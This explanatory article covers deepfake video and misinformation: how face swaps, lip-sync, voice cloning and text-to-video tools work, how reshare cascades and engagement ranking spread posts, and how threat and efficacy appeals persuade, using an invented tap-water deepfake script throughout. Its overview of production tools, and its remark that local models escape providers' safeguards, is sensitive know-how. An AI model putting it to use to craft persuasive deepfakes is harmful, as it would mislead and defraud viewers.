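# Deepfake Video and the Spread of Misinformation: How Threat and Efficacy Appeals Travel

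## Deepfakes, misinformation, and what counts as a threat or efficacy appeal

A deepfake video is made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to look like real footage of something that was never filmed. Deepfakes are a type of synthetic media, which includes all images, audio and video that AI generates wholly or in part, whether or not anyone means to deceive with them. An AI-generated cartoon, for example, is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for real footage. In their review of the field, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) reserve "deepfake" for media that AI played a material part in making and that are plausible enough to create "a credible false impression about who did what, when, or where".

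Deepfake videos appear on social media alongside many other kinds of false posts. Some of these posts warn of a danger, which communication researchers call a threat appeal, and some offer a way to deal with one, which they call an efficacy appeal. A single post can contain both. For example, a deepfake could show a doctor falsely claiming that a contaminant in tap water destroys kidneys, that it is in your city's supply, that a certain filter removes it, and that anyone can fit the filter in a minute.

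### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who shares it. When that person intends to deceive, it is usually called disinformation. The same video can therefore have a different label depending on who shares it. A filter seller who makes the tap-water video to increase sales is spreading disinformation. If a customer's sister believes the doctor in the video and forwards it to the family group chat, she is spreading misinformation, and may well be doing so out of kindness.

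Someone who sees only a post can seldom tell whether the person sharing it meant to deceive. In *MMMMM*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) built a classification of misleading image posts from X (formerly Twitter). They dropped the intent category that earlier schemes had included, reasoning that annotators cannot judge intent reliably from content alone. For the same reason, "misinformation" is the safer general word, and "disinformation" fits only where there is evidence of what the sharer knew.

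### Miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media

False posts with pictures or videos do not always involve AI. The simplest kind is miscaptioned media, which pairs authentic footage or images with a false description of what they show, or of where or when they were recorded. Real footage of brown water running from a tap abroad becomes misinformation when a caption says the tap is in your city. Borenstein and colleagues sort these mismatches by what the caption gets wrong, for instance the place, the time, the event or the identity of the person shown.

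Edited media are authentic recordings that someone has changed with ordinary software. An editor might cut the words "there is no evidence that" from the start of a doctor's sentence in an interview. Gazis and colleagues give the example of a news photograph in which someone has thinned out the crowd or erased a banner, which changes the impression an event makes without inventing anyone's presence or words. *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (2020), an interview and diary study, uses "cheapfakes" for both miscaptioned and conventionally edited material, to distinguish them from deepfakes.

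The remaining kind is AI-generated and AI-altered media, in which a model has produced all of the content or a decisive part of it, such as the face, voice or mouth movements.

These kinds overlap. Gazis and colleagues point out that current production methods mix AI synthesis with conventional compositing and retouching, then compress the result to suit a platform. People also disagree about how to classify posts. For *MMMMM*, two of the researchers labelled the same 100 posts and agreed on the main way the image misled in 65.2% of cases. That is respectable for a scheme with 25 fine-grained categories, but it means that counts of "AI-generated misinformation" depend somewhat on who labels the posts. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked media with data up to late 2023, found that fact-checkers encountered hardly any AI-generated images before 2023.

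The definition in *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* treats visual misinformation as a property of a post in its context, not of the image or video file. An unaltered photograph of a crowd misleads only when a false claim accompanies it. A fact-checker who reposts the tap-water video with an accurate correction across the top is sharing a deepfake but not misinformation.

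### How deepfake video is made

Face replacement, or face swapping, puts one person's face on another person's body in existing footage. The software takes the identity from a picture of the first person and the expression, head position, gaze, lighting and background from the footage. Early systems used an encoder, a neural network that compresses a face into a numerical description, and a decoder, which rebuilds a face from it. The maker trained a decoder on each of two people and then fed one person's expressions through the other person's decoder, so every new victim required new training. According to *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, later systems such as SimSwap could transfer faces that were not in their training data, and the most recent ones build on diffusion models, which form a picture by removing noise step by step.

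Face-swapping models are hard to train partly because changing a person's identity alters very little of the picture. In *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the likeness between the swapped face and the right one varied by more than 0.75 on their similarity scale across their test videos, while the ordinary training error varied by less than 0.05. A model could therefore put in the wrong face with almost no penalty. They added a face-recognition network that scores the output for likeness during training, and confined the computation to the region around the face. Their system runs at 20 frames a second on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, and stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes. Deep-Live-Cam, a publicly available tool of the same general type, works on recorded video and live webcam streams, according to *BabelFake*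 (2026), a multilingual deepfake benchmark. An actor could use such a tool to play the tap-water doctor with a real doctor's face.

Lip-syncing changes the words in real footage of a real speaker. The maker first needs new audio, which voice-cloning software can produce in the speaker's voice from typed text or by converting a recording of somebody else. A lip-sync model then redraws the mouth, frame by frame, to fit the new sound. Developers commonly train such a model using a second network that has been trained to detect whether a mouth and a sound match. They adjust the lip-sync model until the second network classifies its output as a match. LatentSync, one of the systems in *BabelFake*, is a diffusion model that works directly from the audio, with an extra component that keeps neighbouring frames consistent so that the mouth does not flicker. In the tap-water case, someone using this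 method would start from a genuine television interview with a kidney specialist and change only what the specialist says.

Realistic synthetic speech is easy to obtain. The Deepfakes Tracker, a portal run by the Social Media Lab at Toronto Metropolitan University, lists an ElevenLabs product that generates it from typed text. Large firms make it harder to copy a particular person. Gemini Omni, Google's family of video models, lets users create an avatar with their own face and voice, but they must first record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. At launch, Google also held back the general ability to change the speech in an existing video, explaining in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that it was still testing how to offer this responsibly. Such checks apply only to a service's own users, so they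 don't affect someone who runs a lip-sync model on a home computer.

Text-to-video generation creates a video without editing existing footage. During training, developers add random noise to real videos, a little at a time, until nothing recognisable remains, and the model learns to reverse each step. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the user's written description. Gazis and colleagues see this as a shift from tampering with evidence to fabricating events, since the whole scene can be invented. The tap-water doctor, for example, could have an invented face, voice and consulting room. The video would still be a deepfake, even though it copies no real person, because it passes for a recording.

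In late 2026, this is the easiest method for an amateur. Seedance 2.5, from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, generates up to 30 seconds of video with matching sound in one pass, and users can extend the result to several minutes. They can also supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips for the model to follow, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, announced on 5 November 2026, makes clips of three to 15 seconds. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reported that Google promised more natural speech and proper lip-syncing, and that the Gemini app at first offered the model only to Ultra subscribers. Free users can make three clips a month, each up to 15 seconds long, with the model in Google Vids, a video editor, according to GadgetBond's *Google adds Omni 1.2 Flash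 to Google Vids* (2026).

Google puts SynthID, an invisible watermark that its own tools can detect, into every Omni video. ByteDance added safeguards to Seedance after a copyright dispute with the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). Any list of products soon goes out of date. OpenAI closed the website and app of its Sora video generator on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. ByteDance is reportedly preparing Seedance 3.0 for late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

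### The parts of a threat appeal and an efficacy appeal

Threat and efficacy describe the claims in a false video, not how it was made, and the same claims can appear in typed text. The terms come from health communication research, particularly Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, a theory of how people react to frightening messages.

A threat appeal has two parts, severity (how serious the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach the audience). A harm can be high in one and low in the other. A large asteroid strike would be extremely severe but is very unlikely to affect anyone alive today, while a common cold is mild but likely. An efficacy appeal also has two parts, response efficacy (whether the remedy works) and self-efficacy (whether the audience can carry it out). A kidney transplant has high response efficacy for kidney failure but low self-efficacy, because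 patients can't perform one themselves.

The tap-water video contains all of them, one to a sentence:

| The doctor's words | Part | Type of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a contaminant in tap water that destroys your kidneys." | Severity | Threat |
| "It is in this city's supply." | Susceptibility | Threat |
| "This filter takes it out." | Response efficacy | Efficacy |
| "Anyone can fit one in a minute." | Self-efficacy | Efficacy |

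The script is 29 words long, or about twelve seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. It would fit in a free Google Vids clip if the service accepted the request.

These labels apply to true messages as well as false ones. When a water company finds bacteria in a reservoir, an honest notice to its customers has the same four parts: the bacteria cause illness, they are in your district, boiling the water kills them, and you can boil it at home. The labels also don't describe how a viewer reacts. Someone who lives in another city, or who has just read the water company's test results, may watch the video of the doctor and feel no threat. Researchers therefore distinguish the severity that a message claims from the severity that a person perceives, and do the same for the other three parts. A study may measure the claim or the perception, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the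 other.

Many posts contain only some of these parts. One example in *MMMMM* is a post on X that gives a "70 hour warning" of a major earthquake in Southern California, most likely in Los Angeles or Ventura County, next to a risk map. It claims severity and susceptibility but offers no remedy. The post also shows that identifying a threat appeal is separate from classifying misinformation. Its threat appeal is plain, but Borenstein and colleagues could not tell whether the map was AI-generated, taken out of context or the honest product of pseudoscience, and had to create a new category for it.

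AI-made posts about health do circulate. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK saw between January 2025 and March 2026. It lists harm to individual and public health as one of eight types of possible damage, but rates 66 of the 112 pieces as having little or no potential for specific consequences.

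Two experiments could test which parts of a post like the tap-water video make people share it, and what the synthetic video adds. One would cut the two sentences about the filter and measure whether people still pass the warning on. The other would keep all four sentences but post them as plain text, without the doctor. Most existing experiments on threat and efficacy use written health messages, and most studies of AI-generated posts do not measure threat or efficacy, so an answer has to draw on two largely separate bodies of evidence.

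## How a post spreads: viewers, resharing and ranking

Someone uploads the tap-water video, and the platform shows it to some people. Most scroll past, but a few reshare it. Each reshare brings the video to new viewers, some of whom also reshare it. The original post and all the reshares that descend from it form a tree, which researchers call a cascade. Its size is the number of shares in it, counting the original post.

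### The reproduction number

The growth of a cascade depends on how many people see each share and how likely each viewer is to reshare. Multiplying the two gives the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new reshares that each share produces:

R = viewers per share × probability of resharing

Epidemiologists use the same quantity for the number of people that each patient infects. Suppose that each share of the tap-water video reaches 100 viewers and that 0.6% of viewers reshare it. R is then 100 × 0.006 = 0.6. On average the original post leads to 0.6 reshares, those lead to another 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), the next round adds 0.216, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total settles at a fixed value:

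Expected cascade size = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

For the tap-water video this comes to 2.5 shares, or 250 views. Now suppose the maker adds a more alarming first sentence, and viewers become 15% more likely to reshare. The reshare rate rises to 0.69%, R rises to 0.69, and the expected size rises to 3.2, which is 29% larger. The total grows by more than 15% because the higher rate applies again in every round. How much more depends on where R started:

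| R before | R after a 15% rise | Expected size before | Expected size after | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 150% |

Knowing only that a wording makes people 15% more willing to share isn't enough to work out how much further the post will travel. If R is above 1, each round of sharing is larger than the last, and the cascade stops growing only when too few people are left who haven't seen the post.

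The reshare rate in this example is realistic. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) analysed 40.3 million posts on X about the 2024 US election. The average post was viewed 2,108 times and retweeted 8.31 times, a rate of about four retweets per thousand views.

### What the simple model leaves out

The formula treats all shares as alike, but their audiences vary widely. In Li and Gao's data, the mean was 2,108 impressions and the median was 17. Even if every share had 100 viewers and a reshare rate of 0.6%, about 55% of posts would never be reshared (0.994 to the power of 100), and a small number of large cascades would pull the average size up to 2.5. Real data are even more uneven. *Online propagation of emotions*, a study of posts about celebrity suicides, covers 91,868 cascades with at least one retweet. Their average size was 5.36, with a standard deviation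 of 40.2, yet two thirds of them consisted of one post and one retweet.

The probability of resharing also changes as a post spreads. Liang (2021) argued in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* that as a cascade gets deeper, people influence each other less and similarity between connected users accounts for more of the resharing. If so, a constant R would overstate resharing in later rounds. Overlapping audiences can also reduce later resharing, since friends tend to follow the same accounts and a late reshare may reach people who have already seen the video. But repeated exposure can also increase resharing, because someone who ignored the video once may pass it on after a third friend posts it.

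A study of a single platform misses some of the spread. When the customer's sister forwards the video to the family group chat, she starts a branch in a different app. The formula also takes the number of viewers as given, although on most large platforms a ranking system determines it.

### Broadcasts and long chains

Two cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. A thousand people might all reshare a video directly from one celebrity, or each might get it from the person before. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, introduced a measure of this difference. Structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of accounts in a cascade, where distance means the number of reshare links on the shortest path between them. For a cascade of n accounts, with d(i, j) as the distance between accounts i and j, it is

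ν = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(i, j)

The sum runs over every ordered pair, so it counts each pair twice, and the factor n(n − 1) allows for this.

Five accounts make ten pairs. In a star, four accounts reshare directly from the original poster. The four pairs that include the poster are one step apart and the other six are two steps apart. These distances add up to 16, so the structural virality, which is the average distance between pairs, is 1.6. In a chain, each account reshares from the one before. Four pairs are one step apart, three are two steps apart, two are three steps apart and one is four steps apart. These distances add up to 20, so the structural virality is 2.0.

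The gap between a star and a chain is small for five accounts but grows with the size of the cascade. A star's structural virality stays below 2 at any size, while that of a 1,000-account chain is about 334. Goel and colleagues considered counting the generations in a cascade instead, but rejected this because one long branch would make an enormous broadcast look viral.

Researchers usually have to infer the shape of a cascade, meaning how a post passed from one user to the next. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that platforms such as X, Bluesky and Threads attribute every reshare to the original poster, even when the person resharing found the post through someone else. The risk of error in reconstructing a cascade rises with its size. When a Twitter user shared content without crediting a source, Goel and colleagues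 assumed that it came from the followed account that had posted it most recently. They estimated that this method identified the right source in about 95% of cases overall.

"The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion" analyzed about a billion cascades that began with links to news stories, videos, pictures and petitions posted on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The average size was 1.3, which corresponds to an R of about 0.23 in the simple formula. Only one cascade in 4,000 reached 100 accounts, and even these were seldom long chains. Among videos with 10,000 or more reposts, the median structural virality was below 3, barely above that of a pure broadcast. For videos and pictures, size and structural virality were essentially uncorrelated. Petitions were the most chain-like, with a median structural virality between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with very large audiences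 post them. Individual cascades varied widely in shape, and one with fewer than 1,000 accounts had a structural virality of 34.

Health information followed the same pattern during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Liang, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *How did Ebola information spread on twitter*, reconstructed the cascades of 192,209 tweets with more than ten retweets each. About 91% of the 12.4 million retweets came directly from the original tweet, and the average structural virality was 2.27. The deepest cascade had 139 generations, but nearly half of the cascades had only one.

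A post can become popular without R, the average number of reshares each share produces, being above 1. Goel and colleagues simulated contagion on a network of 25 million accounts, a few of which had vast followings. The simulation best matched the Twitter data when R was about 0.5. Most simulated cascades died out quickly, but occasionally one reached an account with an enormous audience and became large. The simulation reproduced how often posts became popular, but not the full variety of cascade shapes.

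### True and false news

The best-known comparison of true and false posts, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), also uses Twitter data. It covers stories that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The researchers searched for replies that linked to a fact-check, then traced the post that each reply answered and all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which some 3 million people posted or retweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times. The fact-checkers agreed on what was true or false in 95% to 98% of cases.

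False stories spread further and faster than true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades (chains of reshares) reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The difference was largest for political news and smaller for science, terrorism, natural disasters and similar subjects, which are closer to what a typical false warning is about.

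Differences between accounts do not explain why false stories spread more than true ones on Twitter. People who spread false stories had fewer followers, were less active and had joined more recently than those who spread true ones. After adjusting for such differences in the original poster, Vosoughi and colleagues found that people were 70% more likely to retweet a falsehood than a true story. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally.

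Vosoughi and colleagues proposed novelty as an explanation. They took about 5,000 users who had retweeted these stories and compared each story with a sample of the tweets that the user could have seen in the previous 60 days. They used a statistical model to sort the text into 200 topics and found that false stories differed more from the earlier tweets than true stories did. Replies to false stories also contained more words of surprise and disgust, and the paper's abstract lists fear as well. Replies to true stories contained more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. These results show that false stories were newer to the people who shared them, but not that novelty made people share them, and Vosoughi and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that it did. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* emphasizes emotion instead, and outrage and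 habit are other possible explanations.

The sample may also be biased, because fact-checkers don't pick stories at random and may prefer false ones that are already spreading fast. To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The results were nearly identical, so the fact-checkers' choices are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

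Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread deeper and more broadly, with higher structural virality, and concluded that they relied more on chains of people passing them on. Juul and Ugander (2021) challenged this conclusion in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*. Larger cascades are usually both deeper and broader, so they compared samples of true and false cascades matched to have identical sizes. The differences in shape almost entirely disappeared.

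A higher R is enough to produce this pattern. In the lecture *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explained why for two standard models of contagion. Every tree with four accounts requires exactly three successful transmissions. A higher R makes a cascade more likely to reach that size, but among cascades that do, R doesn't affect who passed the post to whom. True and false stories could therefore spread by the same process, with a higher R for the false ones. In the simple model, a 70% higher reshare rate would raise an R of 0.5 to 0.85 and the expected cascade size from 2 to 6.7.

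After this test, the finding that false stories reach more people still holds, but the idea that they spread in a distinctive way does not. When Juul and Ugander applied the same test to Goel and colleagues' data, the differences in shape between petitions, news, pictures and videos remained, so matching by size does not erase every difference. The result for true and false news matters to anyone trying to identify false posts by how they spread. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander pointed out that restraining large accounts or flagging long chains would slow true news just as much.

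### Engagement ranking

According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), people originally saw posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, and Twitter introduced personalised ranking by machine learning in 2016. Goel and colleagues' data, the Ebola data and most of the years that Vosoughi and colleagues studied come from before the change. Ranking therefore can't be the only reason that false stories spread further, but it now strongly influences how many people see each share.

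Engagement ranking orders a feed by the reactions a model predicts for each post, such as likes, replies, reshares or watch time. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes how the code X released in 2025 builds the "For You" feed. The system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, and machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each one. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. The system then mixes the highest-ranked posts with advertisements and other recommendations.

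X ranks the posts by multiplying the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and adding up the results. Li and Gao report that the code X published in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights, in which a reply counted for 5.0. The table shows how this change could affect two posts, using invented probabilities and keeping the weights for retweets and likes at their 2023 values.

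| Post | Reply | Retweet | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water company's honest notice | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Tap-water deepfake | 0.2% | 3% | 10% | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The genuine notice ranks higher with the old weight because more people reply to it, perhaps to ask whether their street is affected. The deepfake ranks higher once the new weight is used, and neither post's score depends on whether it is true.

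Li and Gao argue that ranking posts by adding up their likes, retweets, replies and quotes favours unreliable content. Likes and retweets take one click, while replies and quotes take some thought, but enough likes can make up for a lack of replies in the total. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for those linking to low-credibility websites and 46.4% for those linking to reliable ones. In simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce the spread of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better.

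This argument calls for caution. Li and Gao tested it on their own reconstruction of the ranking system, not on X itself. They judged credibility by the website a post linked to, so a deepfake uploaded directly to X would have no rating. On the real platform, low-credibility posts received on average about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones. The simulations therefore suggest that a different rule would reduce the reach of unreliable posts, but not that X's ranking gives them a bigger audience than reliable news. Replies are also a doubtful sign of careful thought, since insults count as replies.

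An audit of real feeds adds to that doubt. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the company published the weights. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order.

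The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), as well as more anxiety (0.23), sadness (0.22) and hostility towards the other political side (0.24). Readers felt angrier and slightly more anxious after reading them. Readers only slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the algorithm chose. Internal tests at Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the time people spend on a platform does not always reflect what they say they want to see.

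The result on anxiety is the most relevant to threat appeals, because a frightening warning is likely to express anxiety. But Milli and colleagues did not check whether tweets were true, and an anxious tweet may not contain a threat appeal. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The audit captured a single moment for each person, so it can't show how users change what they post once they learn what the algorithm rewards.

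### When the feed recommends strangers

In a feed limited to followed accounts, a post reaches people who don't follow the poster only when someone reshares it, though that can be many people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, counted the accounts in participants' chronological feeds and found about 7,400 that participants followed and 4,800 that they didn't. The unfollowed accounts appeared because someone the participant followed had retweeted them.

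A recommendation system can skip that step. In X's 2023 code, about half of the candidate posts came from accounts the user did not follow, according to Li and Gao. The code X released in January 2026 still combined posts from followed accounts with posts from across the platform, PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). TikTok also ranks by predicted engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a December 2021 report that it scored each video on the watch time, likes and comments it expected from the user. On a video feed made up largely of such recommendations, an account with no followers can reach a large audience if its first viewers keep watching.

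This weakens the link between followers and reach, and it also changes how R is calculated. The simple model treats the number of viewers and the probability of resharing as separate, but a ranking system shows a post to more people when it predicts more resharing. Suppose that the more alarming tap-water video, with its 15% higher reshare rate, also gets 15% more viewers per share. R becomes 115 × 0.0069, or about 0.79, and the expected size rises by 94%, from 2.5 to 4.8, compared with a 29% rise when the audience stayed the same.

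Cascades also become a poorer measure of reach, because a person who watches a recommended video without resharing it adds a view but does not add to the cascade. A deepfake could have millions of views and a few hundred reshares, and a study that counted only reshares would miss most of its audience.

The pool of posts a feed draws from affects who gets seen, even before any ranking by engagement. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) compares simulated feeds that draw on followed creators with ones that draw on a single global stream. Neither type favoured popular posts. When feeds drew on followed creators, far more posts were recommended at least once, but each typically received fewer recommendations. In the global stream, many posts became too old before anyone saw them. The two types of feed gave similar results for creators, because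 the differences between a creator's posts average out.

### How much depends on a few accounts

A small share of posts on X gets almost all the views. In Li and Gao's sample of 18,884 original posts that linked to news sites of known credibility, the top 10% received 98.1% of all impressions. A small minority of accounts also writes the posts that are reshared more than a few times. In the Ebola data, about 57,000 of the 4.9 million accounts that took part (1.2%) wrote all the tweets with more than ten retweets.

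These figures don't show whether a few accounts share most misinformation. Li and Gao counted the views that posts received, not how many unreliable posts each account shared, and Liang and colleagues did not separate true tweets from false ones. In Vosoughi and colleagues' study, 3 million people shared true and false stories an average of 1.5 times each, but they could still include a small group of very active sharers. To measure the concentration of misinformation directly, researchers would need to count the false posts from every account in a representative sample and calculate what proportion came from the most active accounts.

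Accounts can start large cascades without having the best-connected positions in the network. Zhou, Lü and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond network centrality*, studied posts about COVID-19 on Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo. Instead of the simple model's single reshare probability, they gave each pair of people their own, calculated by multiplying one person's influence by the other's susceptibility. They then used data from one period to predict the "superspreaders" of the next, the 5% of users whose posts started the largest cascades on average. Influence and susceptibility predicted these users better than network position did. Superspreaders tended to reach people who were themselves influential, so their posts kept spreading after the first reshare. An unknown account that posts the tap-water video could therefore start a large cascade if a few influential people pass it on.

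## How threat and efficacy appeals work on a person

A viewer who watches the tap-water video to the end might buy the filter, try not to think about the warning, or conclude that the doctor is a fraud. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1950s, mostly with health messages about topics like smoking, dental hygiene and HIV. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that frightens people in order to persuade them.

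The earliest theories treated fear as an unpleasant drive, like hunger, that people do whatever they can to relieve. They predicted that a moderate amount of fear would persuade best, because a badly frightened person avoids the message altogether. Researchers abandoned these theories in the 1970s for lack of evidence, according to *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French version of their 2000 review. In 1970 Howard Leventhal suggested that a frightened person has two separate tasks, dealing with the danger and dealing with the fear, but he did not explain what determines which task the person takes on.

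### Protection motivation theory

In 1975, the psychologist Ronald Rogers introduced protection motivation theory, which proposes that people decide whether to protect themselves by considering severity, susceptibility and response efficacy. The first version of the theory multiplies these three factors, so someone who is certain that a filter doesn't work has no motivation to buy it, however frightening the contaminant.

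Rogers revised the theory in 1983, adding self-efficacy and the costs and benefits of acting. *When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer security warnings, describes the result as two appraisals:

Threat appraisal = severity + susceptibility − rewards of carrying on as before

Coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − costs of the remedy

The signs show only the direction of each belief's effect, because the theory has no fixed units. In the tap-water video, the reward for continuing to drink tap water is free water with no effort, and the main cost of the remedy is the price of the filter. A seller could therefore increase sales by cutting the price, without changing the warning.

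Protection motivation theory explains why some fear appeals succeed, but Allen and Witte object that it doesn't explain when and how they fail. It also gives the feeling of fear only a small role. If one person leaves the filter on the shelf because the video bored him and another does so because it terrified her, the theory does little to explain the difference.

### The extended parallel process model

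Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model (EPPM) in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She combined Rogers's appraisals with Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling fear. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes the model as a sequence:

1. The person appraises the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop processing the message and do nothing.
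2. If the threat seems serious and likely, they become afraid and appraise efficacy. When the message doesn't mention a remedy, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs.
3. If they believe they can avert the threat, they turn to danger control. They change their attitudes, plans or behaviour to reduce the danger.
4. If they believe they can't avert it, they turn to fear control. They put the subject out of their mind, deny that the danger applies to them, or reject the message as manipulation.

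Perceived threat thus determines how strongly a person responds, and perceived efficacy determines which kind of response it is.

Witte gives warnings about radon as an example of a message that failed at the first step. Radon is a gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 two US government agencies announced that 80 million households should test for it. Tests were simple and inexpensive, but few people responded. People underestimated how serious radon was and assumed their own homes had less of it than average. Making the test even easier would not have helped, because most people never considered it.

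The table applies the model to four versions of the tap-water video. It covers viewers who live in the city, believe the doctor and have no other information.

| Threat | Efficacy | What the doctor claims | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The city's water destroys kidneys. This filter removes the contaminant, and anyone can fit it. | Danger control: the viewer gets a filter. |
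| High | Low | The city's water destroys kidneys. No filter or treatment removes the contaminant. | Fear control: the viewer avoids the subject, denies the risk or turns against the doctor. |
| Low | High | The city's water sometimes has a faint aftertaste. This filter removes it, and anyone can fit it. | Little or no response. |
| Low | Low | The city's water sometimes has a faint aftertaste. Nothing removes it. | Little or no response. |

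Real viewers won't all react as their version predicts. Someone who already drinks bottled water might respond to the second version with danger control, because she has a remedy the doctor didn't mention.

Health researchers usually regard danger control as the good outcome and fear control as the bad one. That makes sense when a warning is true, but the tap-water warning is false. A viewer who buys a filter to control the danger wastes money. If she instead controls her fear by deciding that the doctor is manipulating her, she happens to be right.

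The model also predicts that a more frightening message can suddenly stop working. Witte argued that danger control dominates as long as perceived efficacy exceeds perceived threat. Beyond the critical point, where threat overtakes efficacy, fear control takes over. If a viewer's confidence in the filter stays at 6 on a ten-point scale, raising the perceived threat from 2 to 5 should make him more eager to buy one, but raising it to 8 should make him give up on protecting himself. He would never reach the critical point if his perceived efficacy were very high, and he would reach it as soon as he felt threatened if it were very low.

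Such numbers are only illustrative. Danger to the kidneys and confidence in a filter have no common unit, and Witte describes the comparison as subjective, so a researcher can't easily predict where the critical point lies.

People who feel threatened often want to know what they can do. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, authorities in other European countries tried to lower the perceived threat by reassuring the public that their own reactors were safe, but they neglected efficacy. Witte cites an opinion poll near two French nuclear power stations in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened.

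### Do threat and efficacy add or multiply?

Rogers and Witte expected threat and efficacy to strengthen each other. If so, a frightening claim about tap water should persuade people to act only when they also believe in a remedy. A simpler possibility is that threat and efficacy have separate effects, so the claim would raise the share of people who act by the same amount whether or not they believe in a remedy. The table uses invented percentages to show how many viewers would take some precaution under each view.

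| Pattern | Low threat, low efficacy | Low threat, high efficacy | High threat, low efficacy | High threat, high efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Multiplying | 5% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Multiplying, with a backfire | 5% | 5% | 2% | 20% |

High threat combined with high efficacy works best in every row, so that result can't settle the dispute. It is more useful to compare the effect of threat at low efficacy with its effect at high efficacy. These effects are both 10 percentage points in the first row, 0 and 15 in the second, and −3 and 15 in the third. Statisticians call a difference between the two effects an interaction.

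To measure the interaction between threat and efficacy, researchers need to randomly assign a large sample of people to the four versions and record what they do. With groups of equal size, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect of threat, so estimating it as precisely takes four times as many people. Measuring denial and avoidance also helps, because the EPPM predicts more of both when threat is high and efficacy is low, and a purely additive account does not.

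Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) lists many of these results as standardised differences (d), which express the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment on smoking, the stronger fear appeal raised intentions by 0.81 when efficacy was high and had no effect (−0.01) when it was low, as the multiplying view predicts. But in Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise, the stronger warning raised intentions by 1.22 when the message included both kinds of efficacy and by 1.42 when it included neither. Wong and Cappella's result deserves more weight because each of their comparisons involved nearly 280 people, giving a margin of error of roughly 0.24, while each of Wurtele and Maddux's involved 40, giving a margin of about 0.7.

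### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. In the main meta-analyses of fear appeals, frightening messages persuade people somewhat better than milder messages or no message, but the results differ on what happens when efficacy is missing.

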